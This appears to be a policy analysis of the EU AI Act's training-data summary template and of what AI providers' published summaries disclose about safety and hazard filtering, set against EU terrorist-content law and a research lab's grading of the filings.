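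| Subject | Outline, January 2025 | Final template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | A number for each type of data | One of three broad bands |
| Size of each source | Required for each type of data | Not required |
| Public datasets to name | Over 5% of the data in the category | Over 3% of public data of that type |
| Unlicensed private datasets | Main ones, with identifiers and links if available | Names only if publicly known |
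| Crawled domains | Top 10% for each type of data | Top 10% "in a representative manner" across types |
| Removed content | What the provider deemed unwanted, with a list of measures | General description of measures against illegal content |

Most of these changes reduced what providers disclose, although the lower limit for public datasets increased it. The loss of exact sizes also makes filtering harder to assess. If providers had reported how many tokens of public data remained after filtering, readers could have compared that figure with the published sizes of the named datasets to estimate roughly how much was missing.

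#### Objections to the outline

In *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation objected to the outline's use of the word "unwanted". They argued that letting providers decide for themselves what was unwanted gave them too much discretion and left people without enough certainty about whether their rights had been respected. The outline also failed to mention the removal of personal data. The two organisations wanted more information about processing, and argued that details of filtering methods in particular would help consumer groups and human rights bodies judge whether a provider was trying to prevent harmful or discriminatory output. They warned that without enough technical detail, the template could become "a performative exercise".

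The objection was sound but limited. Under the outline, one company could have listed weapons, abuse and personal data as unwanted, while another listed only duplicate pages, and both would have complied. The final form could have required every provider to address a fixed list of subjects, with room to add others. Instead, it limits the mandatory field to one fixed category, content illegal under EU law. This reduces the provider's discretion over the definition, but it also excludes hazardous data that is legal.

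In its summary of the 2024 consultation, the European AI Office reported that industry opposed disclosing "specific data treatment processes" and the precise composition of the data. Companies argued that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities or harm their competitive position. Rights holders and campaign groups replied that trade secrets should not prevent the disclosure of essential information, and asked for "data-cleaning standards" where providers used synthetic data.

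The subject attracted little attention outside these groups. *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template*, a client briefing from the law firm Jones Day, mentioned the field on unwanted content. *How to train your GPAI model*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, described the processing section of the same outline only in terms of copyright opt-outs.

#### What is known about the change

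The AI Office planned to present the template at the end of February 2025 and adopt it by the end of June. Slaughter and May expected working groups to discuss a full draft. At some point the Commission showed developers and rights holders the combined feedback on its preliminary approach, according to MLex's *AI developers, right holders see feedback on EU template*. The Commission also presented a draft to representatives of the member states and to a working group of the European Parliament. It took account of comments from 111 organisations and individuals in the final template, which it published on 24 July, nine days before the duty began to apply.

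The official accounts of this process, in the Explanatory Notice and the European Commission's *General FAQ*, list the steps but do not reproduce the drafts or explain why "illegal" replaced "unwanted". Blankvoort and colleagues had similar difficulty when they tried to work out an ideal answer to each field. They write that the final drafting took place "behind closed doors" and that they could not tell why the Commission had chosen some fields and left out others that seemed just as plausible.

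The Commission explains its general approach to trade secrets by saying that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges it to balance the interests of everyone concerned, and that it therefore set a different level of detail for each kind of source. Providers need to disclose little about licensed data, because the rights holders signed the agreements and already know about them, and more about public datasets, because anyone can download them. The exact mix of sources and the way providers curate their data stay confidential. In the version of 24 July, the footnote meant to cite case law supporting the use of broad size bands reads only "Ref to ECJ case-law aligned with this approach".

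This reasoning explains why the final field calls for a general description, but it doesn't fully explain the change of subject. The European AI Office already applied this principle in January, when it promised to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe", and it still included unwanted content as a subject. A provider can say that it removed weapons-related chemistry without revealing how its classifier works. The principle alone can't have required the change, although the Commission may have given it more weight after hearing from providers.

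Open Future, which had campaigned for a more demanding form, blames "strong industry lobbying" for the lack of detail on data processing and says that the AI Office put simplicity and trade secrets ahead of meaningful transparency. Providers asked for less disclosure and got it, but this doesn't show that their requests led to this particular edit. The Commission could also have narrowed the field to fit the law, since the summary exists to help people exercise their rights under EU law and "unwanted" has no legal meaning. It might even have been responding to the complaint about discretion. The published documents are compatible with all of these explanations.

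### Which hazardous material is illegal in the EU

The mandatory field covers only illegal content, so its usefulness for checking a hazard filter depends on how much hazardous material EU law prohibits. The template doesn't define illegal content, but it singles out child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of material protected by intellectual property rights. Of these, only terrorist content has much to do with weapons.

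*Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (European Parliament and Council, 2021) defines terrorist content and requires services that host users' material to remove such content within an hour of an order from a national authority. It doesn't govern AI training. The template uses the term "terrorist content" without citing the regulation, but the regulation is the obvious place to look for a definition.

Most of the definition concerns incitement, recruitment and threats. One part covers instructions for making or using weapons, explosives or hazardous substances in order to commit or contribute to a terrorist offence. Under the regulation's recitals, these substances include CBRN substances. Some of what developers call hazardous data is therefore clearly illegal to spread. If someone posts instructions for a chemical weapon to help others carry out an attack, a provider's removal of that post from its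 training data belongs in 3.2.

Instructions must serve a terrorist purpose to count as terrorist content. The regulation could be read as applying this requirement only to the "other specific methods or techniques" mentioned at the end of the sentence, which would make all weapons instructions terrorist content. The recital's punctuation favours the narrower reading, in which the requirement applies to every kind of instruction.

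Even on the broader reading, the regulation does not treat material as terrorist content if it is disseminated to the public for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. The authorities must assess the "true purpose", so a propagandist cannot exempt a manual by calling it a textbook.

A virology paper in a scientific journal might report how certain changes affect the way a virus spreads. The paper is meant to inform other scientists and has no terrorist purpose, and the exemption for research would protect it in any case. A developer may still regard it as some of the most hazardous text in the collection, because it contains reliable knowledge that a weapons maker would otherwise have to discover. The developer can remove the paper without having to report the removal in the illegal content field.

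Academic papers made up most of what the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed from the annealing data. Copyright creates an exception. If a provider had obtained a virology paper from a pirate library, removing it could count as a measure against the unauthorised use of protected material, and the provider would then report the removal for a reason unrelated to the paper's contents.

#### Why a classifier cannot settle the question

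Under the regulation's legal test, authorities should consider the wording of the material, the context in which someone published it and its potential for harm. The same instructions could be terrorist content on an extremist channel but legal in a course for customs officers. Much of that context may be lost once a crawler has reduced both pages to plain text.

People who apply the definition in their work also find it difficult. For *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed national authorities, platforms, academics and campaign groups. Most of the experts, including most of those from the authorities, wanted a clearer definition. Several pointed out that the underlying offences come from criminal law, where a court has time to establish intent. One described a video that would clearly have been terrorist content if a university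 had not shared it for teaching. Others said that extremists sometimes disguise their material as journalism or education.

The interviewees had most trouble with the "glorification" of terrorism. The report says much less about weapons instructions, which may be easier to recognise. The interviewees had limited experience with the exemption for research and education, and some authorities said they act only in clear cases and leave educational platforms alone. If a provider took the same approach, its measures against terrorist content would catch openly terrorist manuals but not the scientific literature.

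A developer concerned about weapons knowledge would normally filter by subject without judging whether each document is legal, as both experiments from August 2025 did. One classifier could then remove both an illegal manual and a legal journal article. In section 3.2, the provider would need to describe the classifier only as a measure against illegal content. It could truthfully write that it uses classifiers to remove terrorist content, including instructions for CBRN weapons, and so could a company whose filter removed only the manual.

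## Finding the right summary, and who has filed one

There is no official register of providers' summaries. The best substitute is *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page where the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, links to the summaries it has found and grades them. On 2 December 2026 the page listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary view, need a summary but don't seem to have one.

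### Where providers put their summaries

A provider must publish the summary on its official website and on all the model's public distribution channels, as Slaughter and May explain. If people can download a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the summary should be there too.

In practice, the summaries take work to find. The AI Accountability Lab's researchers had hoped that simple web searches would be enough, but *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes how they stumbled on the dedicated pages where Google, Anthropic and Mistral keep their summaries. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

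The format also varies. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard collected summaries from seven providers and found the same template published in five ways, from PDF forms to a plain text file. Hugging Face had built the summary for its small model, SmolLM3, into an interactive web page, and Maynard had to extract the answers from the page's source code.

Titles can also mislead, so a document's structure is a better guide: a real summary follows the template's three sections. Microsoft's file for its Phi-4 model is headed "Data Summary" and resembles the template, but it doesn't mention the AI Act duty, and Blankvoort and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft meant it as the official summary. A paragraph in a model card can be mistaken for the summary as well. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the passages on training data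 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral published with their new models in late 2025, and OpenAI's was a single sentence.

If the lab's page has no entry for a model, a reader can repeat Blankvoort and colleagues' search. They searched for "public summary of training content" and "Article 53(1)(d) public summary", then checked the page that offers the model's weights or model card, the legal or compliance section of the company's website, and the model's technical report.

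Shortly before enforcement began, Maynard wrote that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not filed summaries on the template, but by 7 August the lab had found summaries from all three. The companies may have published them in between, or Maynard may have missed them. Because even a careful search can miss a summary, it is safer to say that nobody has found one than that the provider has not published one.

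### Which models a summary covers

The template asks for the exact model versions that a summary covers, but many providers name one model and leave out others derived from it. Google filed one summary for each broad category, such as the Gemini Pro family, even though the models within a category were trained in significantly different ways, according to the AI Accountability Lab. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often show important differences.

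When one summary covers a whole model family, it is especially hard to check whether a given model's training data was filtered. Suppose a company filtered the data for its largest model but not for a smaller one it had trained earlier. A sentence about filtering in the shared summary would be true only of the larger model, and the reader would have no way to tell.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models raise the legal question of when a version needs its own summary. The lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. It accepts that if Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may not need a second summary, unless Sol differs enough to count as a separate model. But the lab argues that both are leading models with systemic risk, so it plans to treat such cases as separate models.

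The argument from systemic risk is not very convincing, because the duty to publish a summary doesn't depend on systemic risk. A model's power therefore doesn't settle whether it counts as a separate model. A difference in training content would be a better test, since that content is what the summary describes, but outsiders usually can't apply this test without the summary. A simpler objection to OpenAI's filing is that if OpenAI meant the Luna summary to cover Sol, it should have named Sol there.

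The same check applies to newer releases. The lab's December page has an entry for GPT-6 Astra but none for GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A reader interested in GPT-6.2 Astra should check whether the GPT-6 Astra summary names it and when OpenAI last updated that summary. Even if a provider says its existing summary also covers later releases, a version last edited before a release is poor evidence about any data added for that release.

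If a model is built on another model, readers also need to find the original model's summary. Bielik, from the Polish project SpeakLeash, is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, so most of what it learned came from data that Mistral chose. SmolLM3 also builds on an earlier model, but its summary gives no details of that model. Blankvoort and colleagues did not mark the summary down for this, because they assumed that the earlier model predated the duty to publish a summary and weren't sure what the law requires in that case. When the original model has no summary, the data from which the new model learned most of its science remains undocumented.

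#### Why to keep a copy

A provider can also change a summary after publishing it. The template has fields for the document's version and the date of its last update, and the lab checks whether providers link to earlier versions, but readers can't rely on those links. If a provider adds or deletes a sentence about filtering, anyone who cited only the web address won't be able to show what the document used to say.

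Blankvoort and colleagues therefore saved a PDF of each summary before grading it, and the comparison dataset in Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* also draws on archived copies. Anyone who intends to hold a provider to a statement should also save a copy and note the date.

### How many summaries exist

| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Models that the lab thinks lack one |
|---|---|---|
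| 12 January | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December | 80 | 46 |

The January figure includes Microsoft's ambiguous file for Phi-4. The other four summaries came from Hugging Face, SpeakLeash, the image-model company Bria AI and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project that develops the Apertus models. The researchers had first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none.

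The number of summaries roughly doubled between August and December, but so did the number of models without one. Of the models on the lab's two lists, 66% had a summary in August and 63% in December. The lists are incomplete, so these percentages aren't true compliance rates. Neither list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released five days after the duty began, or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that the lab singled out in August as comparable with the larger American models. The 80 summaries also include several for old Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which don't need one until August 2027.

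Maynard attributed most of the gaps in July to that later deadline for older models. The deadline can't explain the missing summaries for the 46 models on the lab's December list if the lab is right that they are already due. Of these models, 36 come from providers with at least one summary for another model on the lab's page, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. The other ten come from IBM, Writer, Almawave and ServiceNow, which have no summaries there.

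A model without a summary is usually related to one that has a summary. In some of these cases, the provider could resolve the gap by showing that the existing summary covers both models. Other cases are harder to explain this way. For example, Google's video generator Veo 3.1 is unlikely to belong to the Gemini Pro family.

Chinese developers have begun to file summaries. In August the lab knew of only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

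A developer may still describe a filter elsewhere without filing a summary, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, one of the 46 models.

### How the lab grades a summary

The lab grades each summary separately for transparency and usefulness. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade depends on whether people can access the information and understand it well enough to act on it.

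The grades are based on 242 questions, most of them tied to a particular field of the template. For example, one is whether the provider gives its name, and another is whether the contact details lead to more than a general mailbox. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second person checks the result. The lab then multiplies each score by a weight from 1 to 25 that reflects the question's importance. If a section had only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a provider that answered just the first would score 96%.

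The score is the share of available points that the summary earned. Under the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, an A+ requires 95%, a C+ 60%, a C 50% and a D+ 40%, and anything below 25% is an F. The evaluators skip questions that don't apply to a model, and they count optional fields as mandatory to reward providers for disclosing more.

These grades from the December page show the spread:

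| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by then. Seven received an A+ for usefulness, and 27 received a D+ or worse. The seven A+ summaries came from four developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI.

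Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can produce a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This is fair, but some of the small teams had an easier task. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information, and the Apertus developers reported no user data and no crawling of their own. A provider that uses every kind of source can lose points on many more fields.

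The large developers left out things that the template plainly requests. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, and that some, including Mistral, had not identified their crawlers. Most providers said they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but did not say which edition. Omitting the edition also matters for filtering, because someone who knew it could at least examine the raw data that a filter would have had to clean.

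Phi-4 ranks at the bottom, but it also predates the duty to publish a summary, and the lab graded a file that Microsoft had never labelled as one.

#### What the grades mean for a filtering claim

The lab designed its grades for people who want to exercise legal rights, such as copyright holders, and the grades don't measure whether a provider disclosed a safety filter. Its 242 questions follow the template, and only 17 concern Section 3, on data processing. In the January assessment, Apertus and Bria 3.2 both scored 100% for transparency on that section. Their providers had given the information the form requires, which doesn't show that they had removed weapons-related text.

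A good grade also doesn't confirm that a summary is true. The lab assumes that the information is correct unless the summary contradicts itself or contrary evidence emerges later. It chose the weights by its own judgment, and Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested the method with providers, regulators or the summaries' intended users. A provider's grade, whether D+ or A+, doesn't show whether it has a filter or how good that filter is, so the lab's links to the documents are more useful for studying filtering than its grades.

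### What providers have said

Few providers have answered the criticism publicly. Blankvoort and colleagues recount that in January, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv they were working on understanding the requirements, while Mistral did not respond. The researchers asked the four providers with clearly labelled summaries to discuss the study's results, but only the Apertus team had replied by the time they wrote the paper. It agreed that the problems they had identified were real and said it would take them into account in its next summary.

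Open Future suggested two reasons why the large companies had not filed. They may have been waiting for someone else to file first, since nobody could fine them before August 2026. They may also have been reluctant to reveal that they all train on much the same public data. The timing fits the first explanation. Maynard had found summaries for 11 models in July, and the lab had found 39 summaries by the end of the first week of enforcement, but some of that increase may reflect a better search.

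In late August, the European Commission asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

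## What the filings say about filtering

Only one of 16 summaries from nine providers contains the word "weapons", and none contains "CBRN", "biology" or "dual use". In the exception, the chipmaker NVIDIA lists "weapons and criminal-planning content" among ten kinds of material it tries to keep out of the training data for its Nemotron models. None of the nine providers says how much data its filters removed.

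The 16 documents are 15 of the 80 summaries on the AI Accountability Lab's December page, plus a revised version of one of them. They come from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab, xAI and the Swiss project behind Apertus. The other 65 include all the summaries from Microsoft, Amazon, DeepSeek and Pleias, and some of those providers may have written more about hazardous data. A reader can check any of these summaries by searching for the same four terms, and then for "filter" and "safety".

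### "Filtered for quality and safety"

Many of the references to filtering are passing remarks in entries about something else. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the company's text data as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and uses similar words for images, audio, video, public datasets and crawled pages. The summary mentions safety six times in seven pages but never explains what the word means.

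The same sentences appear in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). The three models reached the EU market over almost nine months. OpenAI may have used one filter for all of them, or changed the filter and kept the wording. OpenAI also applies each summary's description of its data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A later version such as GPT-6.2 Astra might therefore fall under a description that OpenAI wrote before that version's release.

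Other companies use much the same language. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) uses the phrase "curated and filtered for quality and safety" in all four entries on types of data. In August the company, by then renamed, issued a second version, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), to cover Grok 4.6. This version adds that the company's public datasets go through "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training", the same wording OpenAI uses. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) describes the text data for its Inkling model with the same list as OpenAI, from "general web content" to "source code", but omits "for quality and safety" after "curated and filtered".

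Nobody outside these companies can tell who wrote the sentences first, or whether Thinking Machines Lab dropped the last four words on purpose. The shared wording may still be accurate, since the companies may well do similar things. But a sentence that fits three companies' data equally well gives a reader little information about any one of them.

### The illegal content field

All 16 documents have an entry in section 3.2, the mandatory field on illegal content, but 13 of these entries are at most three sentences long. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the entry is a single sentence about protective measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Scoring probably refers to classifiers and blocking to excluded websites, but Anthropic doesn't explain either term. The document doesn't mention filtering anywhere else.

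Meta uses the same two sentences in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the Muse Spark model and in the one for Muse Image (2026). It lists "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" and adds that it takes "proactive measures" against illegal content. It's hard to see how summarising a document would keep illegal content out. The AI Accountability Lab's evaluation, *Muse Spark* (2026), gave the data-processing part zero for clarity.

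Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 3B, a small model, is more detailed and describes two stages. Mistral AI first chooses public datasets whose compilers have already excluded illegal and harmful content through "blacklisting, robots.txt, and automated classification". It then applies its own "proprietary filters, deduplication, and safety classifiers" to remove any that remains.

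Two of those six measures don't screen for illegal content. A robots.txt file lets a website's owner ask crawlers to stay away, and deduplication removes repeated text. The first stage also depends on what the compilers did, and the only dataset Mistral AI names is Common Crawl. The model builds on Mistral Small 3.1, which came out in March 2025 and doesn't need a summary until August 2027. According to AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B*, the summary is largely identical to those for the other Ministral 3 models, so comparing them won't help much.

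In these entries, Anthropic, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI all describe their general practices in the present tense. Thinking Machines Lab, for instance, writes that it "performs some filtering to remove illegal data". A sentence like this discloses a practice without stating that the company applied it to the particular model's data. Google and NVIDIA use the past tense, which makes it easier to hold them to what they wrote.

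### When a provider "may" have filtered

OpenAI writes that it screens for illegal content and that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The phrase "may include" means that readers can't be sure OpenAI used any particular one of the four methods.

Google hedges about what its filter targets rather than about the method. It uses the same text for the Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 families, in two filings that are both titled *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Google states in both that data processing "included" safety filtering, which "may involve" removing content that is pornographic, violent or in breach of laws on child sexual abuse material. This wording commits Google to having filtered for safety, but not to having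 removed any particular kind of content.

Google uses the same text for the Gemma 4 and Gemini models, so readers can't tell whether it removed weapons knowledge from Gemma's training data. It has a stronger reason to do so for Gemma, because the Gemma 4 models are open-weight and the Gemini models aren't. Google also put the longest version of its description in the field on copyright opt-outs, so someone who reads only section 3.2 will miss part of it.

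The AI Accountability Lab criticised this kind of language in August, citing Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content. The lab argues that such wording seems informative but leaves people unsure whether the company used the measure for a specific model. It calls the result "dangerously incomplete and misleading" from a legal standpoint.

Some of the hedging has an innocent explanation. A company might use keyword rules on web pages and hash-matching on images, and "may include" is a short way to cover both. OpenAI also intends its summaries to apply to later releases, and it can't promise how it will filter data it hasn't collected yet.

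But these companies were mostly describing work they had already finished. GPT-5.2 reached the EU market in December 2025, and OpenAI dated its summary 30 July 2026. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and Google dated its summary 2 July 2026. Both companies therefore had more than six months to establish which filters they had used.

OpenAI can also be specific about filtering. In the GPT-6 Astra summary, it states that it "filtered the training data for GPT-6 Astra" to exclude websites known for persistent copyright infringement, which it identified partly from a list of notorious markets published by the Office of the US Trade Representative. This statement is in the past tense, applies to a named model and refers to a public list. A similar statement about hazardous data would fit in the optional field, which OpenAI marked "N/A".

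### What the entries on illegal content leave out

The template names child sexual abuse material as an example of illegal content, and the AI Accountability Lab singled out xAI for not mentioning it. The lab published its criticism on 7 August, citing reports in Wired and Ars Technica. xAI's revised summary is dated 12 August. The company had rewritten several entries and added the US list of notorious markets, but the only change in section 3.2 was to the company's name. The same text appears in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026).

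The criticism is fair, but it applies to most of the group. Only Google and NVIDIA mention child sexual abuse material. Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and the Apertus developers don't mention it either. OpenAI's reference to hash-matching does suggest that it looks for such images, since companies commonly use the technique to find them.

None of the nine providers mentions terrorist content, the one kind of illegal content that clearly includes some weapons instructions. NVIDIA comes closest, with "threats and incitement to violence". A provider that removes terrorist manuals may just call them illegal content, so the omission doesn't show that any provider left them in. But readers can't confirm from these entries that any provider filtered out even the weapons instructions that are illegal to spread.

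### The two most specific filings

NVIDIA's summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models has the longest entry on illegal content. The company describes "layered automated and human safeguards" against ten kinds of content, from child sexual abuse material to profanity. It used a guard model, a classifier that checks text for unsafe content, and names the dataset it trained this model on. For data that combines text with images, audio or video, it used two more models as judges. A page in NVIDIA's software catalogue describes a guard model, probably the same one, that is based on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google.

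This is the closest any of the nine comes to a statement about hazardous data, but NVIDIA doesn't say whether "weapons" includes biological and chemical weapons or only firearms and explosives. The other items in the list, such as harassment, hate speech and self-harm, are typical of tools that moderate chatbots. Such a tool can probably detect a request for help with an attack, but it may well let through a journal article about a pathogen, which contains no threat or criminal plan. NVIDIA also claims only to "reduce the presence" of the listed content.

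The company published a second summary in the same file, for an image-reading model released in October 2025. In that summary, it mentions scans for known child sexual abuse images and a screen for explicit or profane material, but it does not mention weapons or a guard model. The company may have expanded its filtering between the two models, or it may have expanded only its description of the filtering.

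Parts of NVIDIA's entries have little to do with removing data. In both summaries, NVIDIA lists "safety-alignment datasets" among its measures against illegal content. These datasets usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The longer entry also mentions safety tests of "world generation", which language models don't do. NVIDIA may have copied that passage from its documents on other products.

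The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5 is more precise about a filter with a different purpose. The developers used a classifier to remove "toxic documents" from the pre-training text. They name the language model it was built on, XLM-RoBERTa, and link to its public training data and their code. In July, however, the published code for preparing text was still that of the previous version of Apertus. They give the size of the text data as 17 trillion tokens, although the template asks only for a range.

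Even the Apertus developers leave out some details. Apertus was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, but they don't say in how many of them the classifier works. They describe toxicity filtering only for text. They ran quality classifiers on "most datasets", which implies that they left some out, but they don't list which.

The Apertus developers are the only ones of the nine to use the optional field. They describe Goldfish loss, a training method that skips about one token in 50 when the model learns to predict text. The gaps stop the model from memorising long passages word for word. This helps with copyright but offers no real protection against hazardous knowledge, because a model can learn what a passage means without memorising it.

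### The filings against the filter checklist

| Provider and models | Illegal content field | Taken, or "may" have been | Other mentions of filtering | Optional field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" | Taken | None | "Not applicable" |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | "safety filtering", which "may involve" removing harmful content | Filtering taken; its targets "may" | Similar text in the copyright field | Empty |
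| Meta: Muse Spark, Muse Image | "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" | Taken | None | "N/A" |
| Mistral AI: Ministral 3 3B | "proprietary filters, deduplication, and safety classifiers" | Taken | None | "NA" |
| NVIDIA: Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | "layered automated and human safeguards" | Taken | Copyright only | Empty |
| NVIDIA: Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL | Scans for known abuse images; screening for explicit material | Taken | Copyright only | "N/A" |
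| OpenAI: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Screening that "may include" four methods | Screening taken; each method "may" | "quality and safety"; piracy; personal data | "N/A" |
| Swiss National AI Institute: Apertus 1.5 | "we remove toxic documents" | Taken | Opt-outs, personal data, toxicity | Used, for memorisation |
| Thinking Machines Lab: Inkling | "some filtering to remove illegal data" | Taken | "curated and filtered" | "N/A" |
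| xAI: Grok 4.5 (two versions), Grok Voice | "filtering, keyword-based rules and model-based classifiers" | Taken | "quality and safety"; personal data; piracy in the two later documents | Empty |

"Taken" means only that the provider states it as a fact, including as a general practice. Three of the seven facts on the filter checklist separate the filings further:

| Provider | Hazard named | Method | Amount removed |
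|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Four general terms | Not stated |
| Google | Pornographic, violent and child abuse content | "Safety filtering" | Not stated |
| Meta | None | Four general terms | Not stated |
| Mistral AI | None beyond "illegal and harmful" | Types of filter, none identified | Not stated |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Ten kinds, one of them weapons and criminal planning | Guard model trained on a named dataset | Not stated |
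| NVIDIA, Nemotron Nano | Child abuse images; explicit and profane material | Image scans, rules and models | Not stated |
| OpenAI | None | Four possible methods | Not stated |
| Swiss National AI Institute | Toxic text | Classifier identified, with links to data and code | Not stated |
| Thinking Machines Lab | None | "Some filtering" | Not stated |
| xAI | None | Types of filter, none identified | Not stated |

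No provider gives a threshold or an error rate for any safety filter, and none lists the datasets that a safety filter skipped. NVIDIA mentions benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but reports no results.

#### What a hazard filter would have had to cover

In their entries on data sources, the providers report a lot of scientific material. OpenAI reports scientific and technical datasets, and lists academic, research and patent repositories among its most relevant crawled sources. Thinking Machines Lab reports academic papers, and Mistral AI reports academic and technical repositories. NVIDIA lists biomedical text, academic papers, patents and a private chemistry dataset. Nearly all of this is presumably harmless and useful. But collections like these would include hazardous biology and chemistry, and no provider explains how it screened the collections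 for it.

Synthetic data can reintroduce material that filtering removed. NVIDIA reports that a "substantial proportion" of its data is synthetic, and it names more than 60 models from other developers that helped produce it. NVIDIA states that its guard model also screened synthetic text, but no other provider in the group explicitly reports such screening.

To train GPT-5.2, OpenAI used text generated by GPT-5, its o-series and the GPT-4 family. The GPT-4 family includes models from long before the duty to publish a summary, so a reader trying to trace that text will soon find no more documents to check. OpenAI also trained on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings. The only filtering it mentions in that entry is for personal information.

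Developers can also add new data after the original filtering. xAI writes that Grok 4.5 is "continuously refined on new data", and for Grok 4.6 it added records of how people work in Cursor, a programming tool. xAI repeats its sentence about filtering for quality and safety after mentioning the new data, but doesn't say whether it ran the same filter on that data.

### Three reading errors

#### Taking "safety filtering" to mean weapons knowledge

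Where these providers explain what they filter, they mostly mention sexual content, violence and abuse. Google's examples don't include weapons, and in NVIDIA's list weapons are half of one of the ten items. The safety filtering that the Beam developers described didn't target weapons either. A reader worried about bioweapons may therefore be wrong to assume that "filtered for safety" means the company removed information about them.

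OpenAI and xAI also use the phrase for images, audio and video as well as text. That fits ordinary content moderation better than a filter for technical knowledge, most of which is in text. Either company could still have a weapons filter that it describes with the same phrase, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether they filter CBRN data.

#### Taking a toxicity filter for a hazard filter

Toxicity classifiers generally detect insults, hatred, threats and similar language, while hazard classifiers detect dangerous knowledge. A toxicity filter would probably drop an angry forum post that insults a politician and keep a calm paper on how a pathogen spreads, while a filter for weapons-related biology would do the opposite.

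Hateful and dangerous content overlap a little, because an extremist manual may be both. But the science that most concerns biosecurity researchers usually contains no hateful language. Quality classifiers may even favour documents that a hazard filter would remove. The Apertus developers favoured educational and scientific documents, and a classifier that gives high scores to clear, informative writing would tend to keep a good virology paper.

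The Apertus developers don't claim to have filtered out weapons knowledge, but readers could easily think they did, because their entry names a method and includes links, as a good account of a hazard filter would. The developers use public data, so outsiders can at least check what the filter left in.

#### Taking silence as proof that no filter exists

Providers don't have to mention filters for legal material, so a provider may filter carefully and still leave this out of its summary. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard similarly reads a blank answer about data sources as "not stated" rather than "No". Anthropic doesn't mention safety filtering in its summary for Claude Opus 5, although its researchers had published a detailed experiment on filtering CBRN data a year earlier. The experiment shows that the company was familiar with the idea,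 but not that it filtered the data for Claude Opus 5.

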